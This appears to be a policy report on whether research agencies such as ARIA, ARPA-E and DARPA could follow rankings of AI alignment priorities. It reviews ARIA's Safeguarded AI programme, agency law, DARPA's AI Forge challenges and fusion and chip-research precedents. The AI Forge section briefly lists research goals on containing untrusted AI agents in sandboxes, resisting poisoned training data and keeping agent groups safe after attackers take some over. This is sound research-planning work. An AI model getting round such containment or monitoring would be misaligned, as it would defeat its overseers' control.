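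#### Progress by December 2026

The programme is due to end in late 2027, and there is little to judge it by yet. A cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, by early December the agency had still not named the successful teams and was accepting further proposals on a rolling basis. Teams will build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and a central group of hackers will attack each verified system. This copies the most convincing feature of HACMS and gives ARIA a result it can measure before the programme ends.

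Earlier projects have produced some groundwork. A team studying drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. ARIA lists several theory projects as closed and others as active, but doesn't say whether any closed ones ended early. Nobody has yet demonstrated the AI-controlled grid or supply chain promised in the 2024 thesis, and the programme no longer depends on one.

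### How contrarian was the bet?

Dalrymple presented the programme as a bet against common opinion, writing that people generally considered quantitative safety guarantees impossible or impractical and that very little research was going into them. The two areas closest to the programme later ranked low in the IAPS survey, which partly supports him.

But he was hardly alone. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known researchers in AI. The 2024 paper lists seven research agendas of the same kind, six of them by other people, and the oldest dates from 2020. The first Singapore Consensus also gave space to guaranteed safety, but that is weaker evidence because Bengio, Russell and Dalrymple all contributed to it.

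The co-authors had also endorsed weaker claims than those ARIA's programme relied on. They recommended a portfolio that included cheaper methods, such as evaluations, and expected some benefit from partial success. Dalrymple went further in his thesis. He expected to show that verified AI could compete commercially, and hoped that this would persuade rival powers to accept limits on all other AI. These were the boldest parts of the plan, and ARIA has since abandoned or postponed most of them. The remaining claim, that AI can make software cheaper to verify, is much less controversial.

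### What a ranking would have changed

A ranking would probably not have led ARIA to start the programme. None of the rankings discussed earlier existed in early 2024. If ARIA had followed the IAPS results in order, it would have funded evaluations, which Dalrymple regarded as inadequate on their own. The survey's table of disagreements might have pointed a director towards verifiable AI, but Dalrymple already had the idea and knew the people who shared it.

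The survey came out about six months before ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award, so it could have stopped the programme sooner. But a low rank would have counted against the whole programme, including the tools that ARIA later decided to expand, and would not have shown that companies were about to make one part redundant. A forecast of AI capabilities was more useful for the decision to cancel the award than a ranking of research areas, and METR's measurements served as a rough forecast.

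The critics' objections would not have led ARIA to the same decision either. Some of them accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with world models and specifications. Dalrymple cancelled the award because AI was improving faster than he had planned for. The critics may still have been right that world models and specifications were the hard part. When ARIA moved from grids to software, it chose problems that need a much simpler model of the world, although it gave urgency and faster feedback as its reasons.

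A favourable ranking might have kept the award going. If a committee with Bengio and Russell on it had made guaranteed safe AI a national priority in 2024, the competing teams could have cited its report, and ARIA's leaders would have had to explain why they were departing from it. They would still have been legally free to do so, but it's hard to imagine them settling the matter in one conversation and a phone call. However, a plan for AI research may need to change within months, so fixed priorities may suit it less well than they suit telescopes, which take decades to build.

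ARIA may still have made the wrong choice. If companies' models turn out to be poor at the kinds of proof the programme needs, ARIA will have cancelled work that could have filled the gap, with little time left to restart it. It might have been worth a few weeks' delay to ask outside specialists whether the models were likely to be good enough at these proofs.

### Is it still alignment research?

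The original programme was alignment research in the broad sense used here because it aimed to make powerful AI systems act within agreed limits, though it never tried to give them good goals. Ammann described the approach as safety engineering, a way to contain a highly capable system while still getting useful work from it.

Most of the new applications fall outside even the broad definition. A verified firewall protects a water company from attackers, including attackers who use AI, but it doesn't make any AI system behave as intended. It belongs with the societal resilience work that the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists separately. Hatfield-Dodds had made much the same distinction. He favoured using AI to write verified software, but said it was no substitute for working on the safety of AI itself.

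The tooling is closer to alignment. Some of the theory teams still study how to prove properties of neural networks that control physical systems. The work on helping people supervise fleets of AI agents is a form of scalable oversight. When an AI agent writes a program and proves that the program meets a specification, people can rely on the program without trusting the agent, which is a small version of what the gatekeeper was supposed to do.

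The programme also depends on alignment research that others will have to do. One of Ammann's open questions is whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030, which affects how much they can help ARIA's researchers. A total for Britain's alignment spending should therefore include only part of the £59 million. Most of the rest of that total would come from other sources, such as the government-backed Alignment Project.

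## What governments and laws can require of these agencies

The law that created ARIA allowed it to cancel the £18 million award without consulting outsiders, but would also have allowed it to consult a ranking first. ARIA's staff prefer to choose their own problems, and ministers have promised to let them, but this is policy and custom rather than law. ARPA-E and DARPA have less legal freedom, mainly because ARPA-E exists to serve energy policy and DARPA exists to serve defence.

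### What ministers can make ARIA do

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* is short and mostly permissive. ARIA may carry out research in any science or technology, including the social sciences, or fund others to do so through grants, loans, investments or prizes. It must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life. The Act sets no more specific mission than this, so alignment research easily qualifies, as would research on almost any other topic.

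The Act's best-known clause, on tolerance of failure, is also only a permission. ARIA "may" give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure, so it could fund only safe projects without breaking this clause. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), between the agency and its sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is inconsistent on this. One paragraph refers to a "statutory responsibility" to tolerate risk, while the summary of the Act at the end correctly calls it a discretion. If a consensus ranking made ARIA more cautious, critics would struggle to show that it had broken the law.

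Ministers can give ARIA orders about its research, which it must follow, only when the Secretary of State considers this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". This power is narrow for most subjects but may be broader for AI. A minister who thought a hostile state might exploit weaknesses in AI systems could plausibly direct ARIA to work on them, and could use a ranking to decide which ones. Ordering the agency to work through a whole list of alignment problems would be much harder to justify.

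A minister could also try to make ARIA's funding depend on its use of a ranking. The Secretary of State funds ARIA through grants and may attach conditions to them. Parliament gave repayment as an example but did not prohibit any conditions explicitly. However, a court might treat this requirement as a direction, which Parliament allowed only for national security.

Ministers can also influence ARIA through appointments, which is slower but legally more secure. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and all the other non-executive board members except the government's chief scientific adviser, who sits on the board automatically. Non-executives must be in the majority, and the Secretary of State can remove the appointed ones on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. The chair appoints the chief executive, for up to five years at a time. Ministers chose the first chief executive,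 but could have blocked the second, Kathleen Fisher, only on national security grounds. A minister who wanted ARIA to follow a ranking could appoint a sympathetic chair and wait for the chair to appoint a sympathetic chief executive. Ministers can't threaten ARIA with early closure, because the Act rules out dissolution for ten years and then requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

The framework agreement protects ARIA's independence more than the Act does. In it, DSIT accepts that ARIA, not ministers, decides the portfolio of programmes, and that people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects get money. DSIT can start a review of the agency's performance in its first ten years only if ARIA agrees. But the agreement gives neither side any legal powers, so a later government could ask to rewrite it.

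ARIA's framework agreement with the UK government has already been amended in a way that suggests how a research ranking might be added. According to the web page for the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), the two sides added a sentence in April 2023 under which ARIA will "have regard to" its projects' contribution to climate targets, without prejudice to its freedoms. A similar sentence about a ranking of alignment research would oblige ARIA to consider the ranking without changing who chooses its programmes. The agreement was due for review by January 2026, but the page lists no later change.

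The agreement also provides for a forum that meets twice a year to turn the policy priorities of the UK's four governments into scientific challenges and present them to ARIA's leaders. Anyone with a ranking of research priorities could ask one of those governments to bring it to the forum. ARIA would have to listen, but it has not committed to funding anything presented there.

### ARPA-E's statutory mission

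Congress was more specific with ARPA-E. Under the U.S. Code, the agency's purpose is to overcome long-term, high-risk technological barriers to the Energy Department's energy and environmental missions. Its goals include cutting energy imports and emissions, using energy more efficiently, and keeping an American lead in energy technology. In 2020 Congress added goals for managing radioactive waste and for the security and reliability of energy infrastructure, so legislators can redirect the agency by amending its goals.

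This stops ARPA-E from following a general ranking of alignment research. It could perhaps fund a provably safe controller for a power grid under the infrastructure goal, but it would have trouble justifying funding for a method of supervising chatbots, however highly experts ranked it.

The law also includes something close to the rule of additional effect. As far as practicable, ARPA-E's director must avoid duplicating other agencies' work, and must fund a project only if the applicant has tried hard enough to find private money or indicates that the project isn't commercially viable on its own. Each year the director must also tell Congress when and why the agency has funded work in areas where industry is already active. If many companies already work on a ranking's top priorities, as they do on evaluating dangerous capabilities, a programme director who follows the ranking gives the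 agency's head more to explain to Congress.

Some of the programme directors' discretion also has a legal basis. Congress made them responsible for setting their programmes' research goals and for choosing projects on merit, after considering novelty, technical quality, the applicants' abilities and commercial prospects. It didn't require them to follow reviewers' scores. An agency head who gave them a fixed list of goals would arguably be taking over their statutory job, although the head must approve every new programme and can refuse any that doesn't fit.

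### Who steers DARPA

DARPA belongs to the Defense Department, whose leaders choose its director and can assign it work. Congress votes its budget and can attach conditions to it. One such condition was the Vietnam-era requirement of a military purpose, usually called the Mansfield Amendment. Congress softened the wording about a year later, but DARPA's managers still need a defence reason for what they fund. A ranking based on harm to the public, like the IAPS survey, doesn't provide that reason, so a manager would have to work out separately why the research matters to the armed forces.

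DARPA's directors have changed its direction as much as legislators have. George Heilmeier pressed artificial intelligence researchers to show how the military would use their work, and Tony Tether relied more on go/no-go milestones. Neither needed a new law, because a director can change which kinds of programme are approved. A future director could use a ranking of research priorities to make those decisions, and managers who disliked it could do little except leave.

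### The AI Action Plan's instruction to DARPA

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House made a direct request to DARPA. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a report on research challenges, quotes the plan's call to "Launch a technology development program led by DARPA", working with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. Control here means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, which covers much of what this field calls alignment. Adversarial robustness means continuing to work properly under deliberate attack.

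According to Breaking Defense, the White House justified the request in its plan by arguing that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. The request isn't a law, and the House Science Committee (2026) has referred to the plan's contents as "policy recommendations". But DARPA is part of the executive branch, and its leaders would need a good reason to ignore a request that names the agency.

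They didn't ignore it. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. These participants reached consensus on 15 challenges, five under each of the plan's headings. Among them are:

- finding which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, so that operators can predict its behaviour under stress
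- tracing a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals
- building "sandboxes" that limit what an untrusted AI agent can do, with proof that the limits hold
- training models that stay safe even if some of their training data is malicious
- designing groups of AI agents that keep cooperating properly after an attacker has taken over some of them

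DARPA numbered the challenges but did not rank them. In the control group, for instance, the order runs from building a model to deploying and testing it. The consensus was unusual because it came from agencies and companies, which agreed on what they needed before DARPA invited universities to do the research. In a decadal survey, researchers agree on what they want to do and ask agencies to pay for it. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announcement of 1 June, the list will serve as a roadmap for the programme.

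AI Forge is a fairly clear example of an ARPA-style agency working on subjects that someone else chose. Its three headings match the Action Plan's, and DARPA reports that it drew on conversations with the people who wrote the plan. If the White House had named other subjects, DARPA would presumably have organised a different programme. However, DARPA had been funding work on adversarial robustness since 2019, and its own staff may have suggested some of the topics to the White House. If so, the White House was partly telling DARPA to do what it already wanted to do.

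The White House left the choice of problems within each subject open, and outsiders tried to influence that choice. Joe O'Brien, who led the IAPS survey, welcomed the plan in IAPS's published reactions and asked officials to add other high-priority topics, especially topics that industry neglects. He gave interactions between AI agents as an example of a high-priority topic. One of the 15 challenges covers groups of agents. Nobody has shown that DARPA included it because of his comment or his survey, and defence agencies that plan to use many agents together had their own reasons to want it.

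DARPA argues that the programme adds to existing research because companies underfund problems that have no immediate commercial payoff. Yet eight AI companies helped to settle the list of problems. Consulting them makes sense because they know best which problems they are not working on, but they also benefit if the government pays for research that they would otherwise have had to do themselves. The published list doesn't show which challenges each company supported or how much that company already spends on them.

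The programme's structure also departs from the usual ARPA model. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), a letter from the DARPA programme manager in charge, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year. Universities sent nearly 130 responses to the first call for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page. Teams then pitch their ideas. According to GovSignals, which hosts a portal for applicants, a governing council passes the winners' names to Riverside Research, which handles the awards. If the council itself chooses the winners, Marge has less discretion than most DARPA managers. DARPA's page doesn't name any winners, so it's too early to tell whether a committee picks different projects from those one manager would have picked.

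DARPA has kept some freedom to revise the plan. It promised to update the challenges every six months, and a second list on the GovSignals portal adds a fourth heading, AI assurance, which the White House had not requested. This heading covers ways to check scientific results from AI systems with more knowledge than the people checking them, a problem the first list had placed under interpretability. The number of challenges under adversarial robustness fell from five to two. Frequent revision keeps the list current, but it could hurt slow research, because a university team whose subject is dropped after six months may have no second grant to apply for.

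### Should ARIA have a mission?

Britain chose not to let ministers steer ARIA in this way. The House of Lords briefing on the ARIA bill records that MPs generally welcomed the new agency in 2021 but raised concerns about its mandate, composition and accountability, particularly its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. The government wanted the agency to be independent. techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA*, a trade association's notice of the launch, describes an agency with £800 million, free of government control, whose researchers would identify the challenges to back.

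The argument for a clear mission draws on DARPA's history. DARPA's customer is the armed forces, which can say which problems matter and buy what works. ARIA has no such customer. A director who develops a verified controller for the electricity grid must still persuade a network company to use it, with no prior commitment from a minister. A mission would also give Parliament a standard for judging the agency.

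But a customer tends to ask for improvements to what it already has. The Air Force saw little value in the stealth aircraft, and ARIA exists partly to fund things that no department has thought to request. A mission set in 2021 would probably not have included the security of AI agents that negotiate with each other, which ARIA chose as a subject four years later. AI Forge is a partial compromise, since the White House named the subjects and left DARPA to find the problems. But DARPA already had experts in those subjects and a department waiting for the results.

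Accountability became an issue again when journalists examined who had received ARIA's money. *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, a joint investigation by Amin and Wichers for Democracy for Sale and the Guardian, found that £52 million of about £400 million allocated over two years had gone to 12 firms with American links. Nine were based in the US, and the other three had American headquarters but had set up British subsidiaries shortly before winning their awards. One day after incorporating a British subsidiary, the venture capital firm Pillar VC received £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers.

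Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told the reporters that the Act requires ARIA to benefit the UK and that it was unclear how these awards did so. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities into the country and uses contracts to ensure that the UK benefits. Normal Computing, among the firms that gave supporting details, said that it had to establish a British operation as a condition of its award and had since invested about one and a half times the award's value in the UK.

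Both of ARIA's figures could be right, since £52 million is 13% of £400 million. Onwurah put ARIA's legal duty more strongly than Parliament did. ARIA must have regard to the desirability of benefiting the UK, which means it has to consider the matter, and the Act expressly allows it to support activities abroad. The awards therefore look lawful if someone at ARIA weighed the benefits. It is harder to judge whether they were wise. ARIA publishes the names of those it funds, which is how the reporters found them, but it is exempt from freedom of information law, so outsiders can't demand its reasoning.

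A ranking wouldn't have settled this dispute. It could have shown that experts considered ARIA's problem important, but the complaint was about which country would profit from the solution. A ranking might help more against the criticism that directors fund whatever interests them. But it would also become a public standard against which MPs could measure every departure, and an agency that had adopted it voluntarily might find it politically difficult to drop.

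### Adopting a ranking voluntarily

None of these laws forbids an agency's leaders from using a ranking. ARIA has the most freedom, because the Act doesn't mention programme directors. The agency may delegate any of its functions to a committee, even one made up entirely of outsiders. ARIA could therefore set up a panel of alignment researchers, let it rank the field's priorities, and give it the power to choose programmes. This would not need a new law, but it would undo the model that ARIA was created to copy, and nobody at the agency has proposed it. More modestly, ARIA could commit to a ranking in its published three-year strategy, since the framework agreement lets the agency decide what the strategy contains.

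Even then, ARIA probably couldn't promise always to follow the list. Under a general principle of British administrative law, a public body with discretion may adopt a policy on how to use it but must stay willing to consider exceptions. If a director proposed an unranked problem and had a strong case for it, ARIA would have to consider the proposal.

At ARPA-E, the natural place for a ranking is the roadmap that the director must send Congress every four years, which describes the strategic vision that will guide the agency's investments. The director may also take advice on the agency's overall direction from committees and from "any professional or scientific organization" with relevant expertise. A ranking of research on AI for energy systems could inform the roadmap without any change in the law, as long as programme directors still set the goals of their own programmes. DARPA's leaders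 have already gone further with AI Forge, by agreeing a list of problems with other organisations and inviting proposals only on those.

The harder constraint is recruitment. Experts leave good jobs for a few years at these agencies largely because they can choose a problem and pursue it. ARIA's leaders could commit its AI programmes to a published ranking of research priorities, but they would then have to find programme directors who wanted to work on problems other people had chosen.

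## Cases in which ARPA-style agencies worked from shared plans

ARPA-style agencies have sometimes worked alongside plans written by others, which gives some history to weigh against the worry that a shared list would drive away good programme managers or favour safe research. DARPA has twice paid for chip research that industry helped to plan. ARPA-E has read fusion researchers' plans mostly to learn what to leave alone. These cases show how much choice an agency gives up when it accepts an outside plan, although none of the plans was a scored ranking like the IAPS survey.

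### SEMATECH

In 1987 American chip makers were planning to buy most of their manufacturing equipment from Japanese suppliers. Fourteen of them set up a non-profit consortium, SEMATECH, to improve chip manufacturing at home. The government considered the industry vital to defence technology and agreed to match the companies' money with $100 million a year for five years, paid through DARPA, according to Azoulay and colleagues.

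Industry proposed the SEMATECH consortium, and in December 1987 Congress passed a law, now in the U.S. Code (2015), that required the Secretary of Defense to make grants to it. The decision followed a long argument over whether the government should help one industry directly, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, by the think tank CSIS. In the same part of the U.S. Code, Congress reserved $100 million of the department's 1988 research money for those grants, so a DARPA manager could not have spent it on another team or problem.

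The consortium aimed to lead the world in chip manufacturing by 1993. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), which Congress had also created, expected spending of about $200 million a year, half of it from the member companies. By the consortium's own account, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, the American industry had regained the lead by 1992. In 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal funding.

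SEMATECH may not deserve much of the credit for this apparent success ahead of schedule. In *A Report to Congress*, the advisory council noted "new strength" among chip makers during 1989, when the consortium was still turning its mission into working programmes. Chip makers' equipment and materials suppliers were still weak. Few researchers have tried to separate SEMATECH's effect from other influences on the industry. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) counted only three studies of the consortium that could be called at all rigorous.

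DARPA regained some discretion after the five years ended. It planned to keep spending $80 million a year on chip manufacturing research, with all of the first year's money going to SEMATECH. After that, other organisations could compete for the funding, and DARPA would choose the projects that best served its own objectives.

SEMATECH shows that an ARPA-style agency can carry out an industry's plan if a legislature tells it to. It is weak evidence that a programme manager can work well from such a plan, because no manager chose the problem or the team. DARPA acted more as a source of money than as the commissioner of a project, the role it had with the stealth aircraft.

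### The Decadal Plan and JUMP 2.0

A better test came in 2021. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an industry body that pays for university research, published a *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*. The challenges it identified included:

- better analogue hardware
- growing demand for memory and storage
- networks that cannot carry all the data people generate
- security weaknesses in connected AI systems
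- computing's unsustainable appetite for energy

In December that year DARPA (2021) announced that it was joining SRC and a group of companies in JUMP 2.0, a programme to address these challenges. Neither Congress nor the White House appears to have ordered this. The call for proposals, Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021), names the Decadal Plan and DARPA's own Electronics Resurgence Initiative as the sources of the programme's most important subjects. Such an explicit link between a plan and a programme is unusual.

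The partners invited universities to propose research centres on seven themes. Some themes, such as memory and storage, communications, and energy-efficient devices, closely match the plan. Security was one of the plan's challenges, but no theme is named after it. DARPA and the companies kept the right to settle the final themes after reading the proposals, so they started from the plan but were not bound by it.

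The programme manager has a smaller role than usual. DARPA and the companies reviewed short outlines from university teams and invited the best to submit full proposals. A governing council then chose the winners. AI Forge, DARPA's newer programme on AI control and interpretability, also has a governing council, so DARPA may be coming to see such a council as the natural arrangement when it shares a problem with other organisations.

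SRC wrote the plan and runs the centres through a subsidiary, so it had a strong incentive to make the centres match the plan. The partners took some precautions against funding the same people again. At least a quarter of the academics in each centre had to be new to SRC's programmes, and at least a quarter had to be early in their careers. Researchers with a good idea but no connection to a large team could submit a two-page proposal, and SRC would pass the promising ones to teams that had reached the second round.

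The plan named subjects, and applicants had to turn them into targets. Each centre working on systems had to define a "quantitative grand challenge" that it would meet before the programme ended, and each centre working on devices had to define how it would measure progress. This is one way to get from rankings, which cover whole areas, to the numerical target that an ARPA-style programme needs. A weakness is that applicants can set targets they already expect to meet, and funders need enough expertise to notice.

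All seven centres started in January 2023, according to DARPA (2023). Each can receive $5 million to $7 million a year for up to five years, so funding all seven for the full term would take $175 million to $245 million. The partners planned a checkpoint after two and a half years, when they could redirect the work but would not reopen the competition. This oversight is much looser than ARPA-E's quarterly reviews.

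It is too early to judge the results, because the partners expect the research to take eight to twelve years to reach products. JUMP 2.0's two predecessors started before the Decadal Plan existed, so their record is not evidence of whether the plan improved anything. Each cost just over $200 million and led to more than 6,000 publications, according to slides that SRC's Younkin (2023) presented at a DARPA meeting.

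DARPA has supported university chip research through partnerships like JUMP 2.0 since 1998. It would probably have funded another round of centres without the Decadal Plan, but a different plan would probably have led to different themes. In JUMP 2.0, then, DARPA consulted a plan and gave it a good deal of weight.

### ALPHA and the gap in fusion research

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. It requires keeping a very hot gas of charged particles, called a plasma, together long enough for the nuclei to react. Most public money goes to two ways of doing this. ITER, an international project, will use huge magnets to hold a thin plasma of about 10^14 ions per cubic centimetre. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a tiny target to a density of more than 10^26 ions per cubic centimetre.

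ARPA-E's staff stayed out of fusion until 2014, partly because they thought it belonged to "big science". *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (Nehl, Umstattd and colleagues, 2019) explains what changed their minds. ITER and NIF each cost billions, largely because ITER's thin plasma needs an enormous vessel and NIF's very dense one needs enormous power in a very short time. Several analyses suggested that an intermediate density would be cheaper, but few people had tried it. Then researchers at Sandia National Laboratories produced significant fusion reactions in that range with a machine built for other purposes at less than a tenth of NIF's cost. Private investors were also becoming interested, and might pay for the next stage if someone showed that a cheaper design could work.

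ALPHA, ARPA-E's first fusion programme, covered plasma densities from 10^18 to 10^23. Teams had to show how their designs could deliver energy to the plasma for less than five cents per megajoule and eventually fire at least once a second. These targets immediately ruled out some ideas, such as compressing the plasma with explosives.

ARPA-E's staff chose this problem by looking at where the established programmes were spending and picking the space between them, not by following a consensus plan. This choice followed the rule of additional effect, and it depended on knowing the mainstream's priorities. If ITER and NIF had both operated in the middle range, ALPHA would have made little sense.

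ARPA-E funded nine teams. One, at the University of Washington, kept a narrow column of plasma stable for 5 to 20 microseconds, thousands of times longer than such columns usually last, and started a company called Zap Energy. Another, at Helion Energy, had raised private money before ALPHA began, so ARPA-E can't take credit for all its progress. Helion fired its machine more than 900 times, but Nehl and colleagues wanted further measurements before accepting its claims. Several of these co-authors helped to run the programme they were assessing.

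### GAMOW and the fusion community's own plan

Scott Hsu directed ARPA-E's next fusion programmes, BETHE and GAMOW. In April 2016, two years before he joined the agency, he told Congress that the Department of Energy had stopped supporting a range of credible but less mature fusion designs in about 2010 and should look at them again. He also asked for work on the engineering that many designs would share. Both programmes grew out of this testimony, according to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (Hsu, Handley and colleagues, 2025). BETHE, announced in 2019, spent $48.4 million, mostly on cheaper designs. GAMOW, announced in 2020, put $29.6 million into 14 projects on materials, magnets, fuel handling and other components. The Office of Fusion Energy Sciences (FES), which runs the department's main fusion research, paid about half of GAMOW's costs.

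Hsu had several shared plans available. He used the department's existing roadmaps to work out what to avoid. When ARPA-E asked researchers for ideas in May 2019, it was "particularly interested" in opportunities that those roadmaps left out. A 2019 National Academies report recommended research leading to a compact, low-cost pilot plant, and ARPA-E's staff argued that their programmes were consistent with this. Since Hsu had described the main ideas in 2016, the recommendation probably helped him justify the programmes more than design them.

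Fusion researchers were also writing their own plan. In November 2018 a senior official at the Department of Energy asked its fusion advisory committee to identify and prioritise research for FES. The first stage of this work produced the American Physical Society Division of Plasma Physics' *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020). Its organisers held workshops and town halls, collected hundreds of white papers and proposals, and tried to reach a consensus across the field. They recommended rapidly expanding research on materials and technology, including several of the subjects in GAMOW.

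GAMOW overlapped with the community plan, but the public evidence does not show that the plan influenced it. ARPA-E published its call for GAMOW on 13 February 2020, before the final version of the plan was published. People at the agency may well have heard the discussions in 2019, and FES, for which the department had ordered the plan, was paying half of GAMOW's cost. But Hsu had already called for this kind of engineering work in 2016.

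There is better evidence of influence in the other direction. The community plan's organisers recommended that FES coordinate with ARPA-E and fund follow-up research on ARPA-E's projects. In 2022 the Department of Energy offered companies up to $50 million to work towards pilot plants. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department drew on reports from its advisory committee and the National Academies. Five of the eight companies it selected had taken part in BETHE or grown out of it. So ARPA-E first funded researchers whom the mainstream programme had neglected, and a programme informed by consensus reports later selected some of them.

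This did not work as well for GAMOW. Many of its teams developed components that were ready to test in a fusion experiment, but Hsu and colleagues report that few could arrange a test. The people running public experiments had other priorities or did not want the risk, and most private machines were not yet powerful enough. A programme manager who ignores a consensus when choosing a problem can still depend later on people who follow it.

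BETHE's technical results were also mixed. ARPA-E wanted at least two or three cheap designs to reach about 10 million degrees for the first time. By 2025 one had done so, and a second had recently started operating. Projects from this period had raised more than $500 million from investors, excluding Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was already raising large sums when it joined BETHE. Four people who used to work on fusion at ARPA-E wrote this retrospective, and Hsu now works for an investment firm. Private investment is also an imperfect measure of success, since nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion.

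#### Exit ramps from a roadmap

In April 2026 ARPA-E promised another $135 million for fusion over 18 months, about as much as it had spent on fusion since 2014. FES had recently published a new roadmap. ARPA-E's director, Conner Prochaska, said in Fusion Energy Base's *ARPA-E Bets Big on Fusion* that his agency would "explore the exit ramps off of the roadmap". He mentioned power conversion, new fuels and advanced materials as possible subjects but left the choice to programme directors, some of whom he had yet to hire.

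Prochaska said that the law forbids ARPA-E to duplicate FES's work, which slightly overstates the actual requirement to avoid duplication as far as practicable. Still, the requirement means that ARPA-E's staff have to read the roadmap closely. This counts as consulting it, because ARPA-E would have been less likely to fund a subject if FES had put it on the roadmap.

An agency may not have the budget for everything on its roadmap. The White House has proposed cutting FES's budget by $50 million, or 6%, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026). If ARPA-E avoids everything on the roadmap and FES can't afford all of it, neither will fund some important problems. ARPA-E could have less to spend as well. Latitude Media's *ARPA-E awards record $135 million to speed commercial fusion energy* reports a proposed cut of 43% to its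 whole budget. Anyone using a ranking of alignment research to find neglected problems would face the same difficulty, because a high rank doesn't mean that someone is funding the work.

### BRAIN 2025

Neuroscientists produced a much larger-scale plan, but for an ordinary funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Francis Collins, then NIH's director, asked a working group to set goals for the BRAIN Initiative. The group's report, *BRAIN 2025*, came out in June 2014 and had seven priority areas, according to NIH (2019). R&D World's *NIH Embraces Bold Vision for BRAIN Initiative* (2014) reported that the group recommended spending $4.5 billion over 12 years and that Collins accepted its recommendations.

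DARPA ran neuroscience programmes alongside NIH's. Some may have covered subjects that also appear in *BRAIN 2025*, but the working group was advising NIH, and overlap alone would not show that DARPA had used the plan. The initiative is therefore a poor test of whether an ARPA-style agency can use a shared plan. Azoulay and colleagues' doubts about the field concern its broad goal, and a DARPA manager could choose a narrower goal that is easier to measure, such as the speed at which a paralysed person can type with an implant.

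Even NIH, which had accepted a plan from outside scientists, came to want more control over the next one. After the first plan, Collins convened a second group to review the priorities, since neuroscience was moving quickly and unpredictably. External neuroscientists chaired both groups, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*. For the next plan, NIH's *BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025), the initiative's own office took charge and worked with its programme staff, and advisers reviewed the result.

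NIH's experience doesn't show whether following a plan leads to better research either. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* covers ten years of grants and the resulting papers and tools. Reviewers for the journal eLife called its evidence of impact incomplete because the study did not compare these grants with others.

### Following, consulting and coinciding

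The table compares the semiconductor and fusion programmes. It leaves out BETHE, which had much the same origins as GAMOW.

| Programme | Shared plan | Who ordered it | Who chose the problem | Manager's discretion | Money | Result so far | Relation to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Industry's proposal | Congress ordered the funding | Chip makers | Very little for five years | $500 million federal, matched by industry | Industry recovered, for disputed reasons | Following |
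| JUMP 2.0 | SRC's Decadal Plan | Nobody | DARPA and companies | Shared with a council | Up to $245 million | Too early to judge | Consulting |
| ALPHA | None | Nobody | ARPA-E's staff | High | Part of about $134 million for fusion up to 2026 | New companies, no power plant | None to follow |
| GAMOW | Fusion community plan | Department of Energy, for FES | ARPA-E's programme director | High, though FES paid half | $29.6 million | Components that few teams could test | Coinciding |
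| ARPA-E's 2026 fusion money | FES roadmap | Nobody ordered ARPA-E to use it | Programme directors, some not yet hired | High | $135 million | None yet | Consulting, to avoid overlap |

SEMATECH is the only clear case here of an ARPA-style agency following a shared plan, and Congress had to take away most of DARPA's choice to make that happen. No programme manager with full discretion in these cases took a shared plan and worked through it. But ARPA-style agencies can still use shared plans. DARPA joined JUMP 2.0 voluntarily, and ARPA-E finds a roadmap useful even when it wants to pursue a different direction.

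This is a small sample of five programmes in two fields, chosen because a plan existed or because the agency deliberately worked outside the mainstream. We can't tell from them how often programme managers read a plan and reject it. Agencies also have a reason to cite a respected plan after they have decided what to fund, as ARPA-E's staff may have done with the National Academies report. Comparing the dates of the plan and the decision helps to detect this, as does checking whether the manager had proposed the same thing earlier.

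### What these fields had that alignment research lacks

Fusion researchers agree on how to measure progress. For many designs, they multiply three properties of the plasma:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

ARPA-E set a series of milestones for its fusion program, BETHE, based on the plasma's temperature and the product of its density and confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma keeps its energy. The first milestone was a theoretical argument that a design could produce net energy. The last was a measured triple product (density times confinement time times temperature) a hundred times higher than BETHE's own target. Each team started at the highest milestone anyone had reached with its design and proposed to reach at least the next one. The first milestone was worth up to $1 million and the later ones up to $10 million. Program director Scott Hsu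 could therefore compare machines that had almost nothing else in common, and could give small awards to early ideas and larger ones to proven designs.

Alignment research has no common measure of progress like fusion's triple product. A monitor's success at catching harmful actions can't be compared directly with the size of a verified program. A ranking can place one of these areas above the other, but a manager can't use it to set the next milestone in either. JUMP 2.0's approach of asking each team to define its own measures would be easier to copy than BETHE's ladder of milestones.

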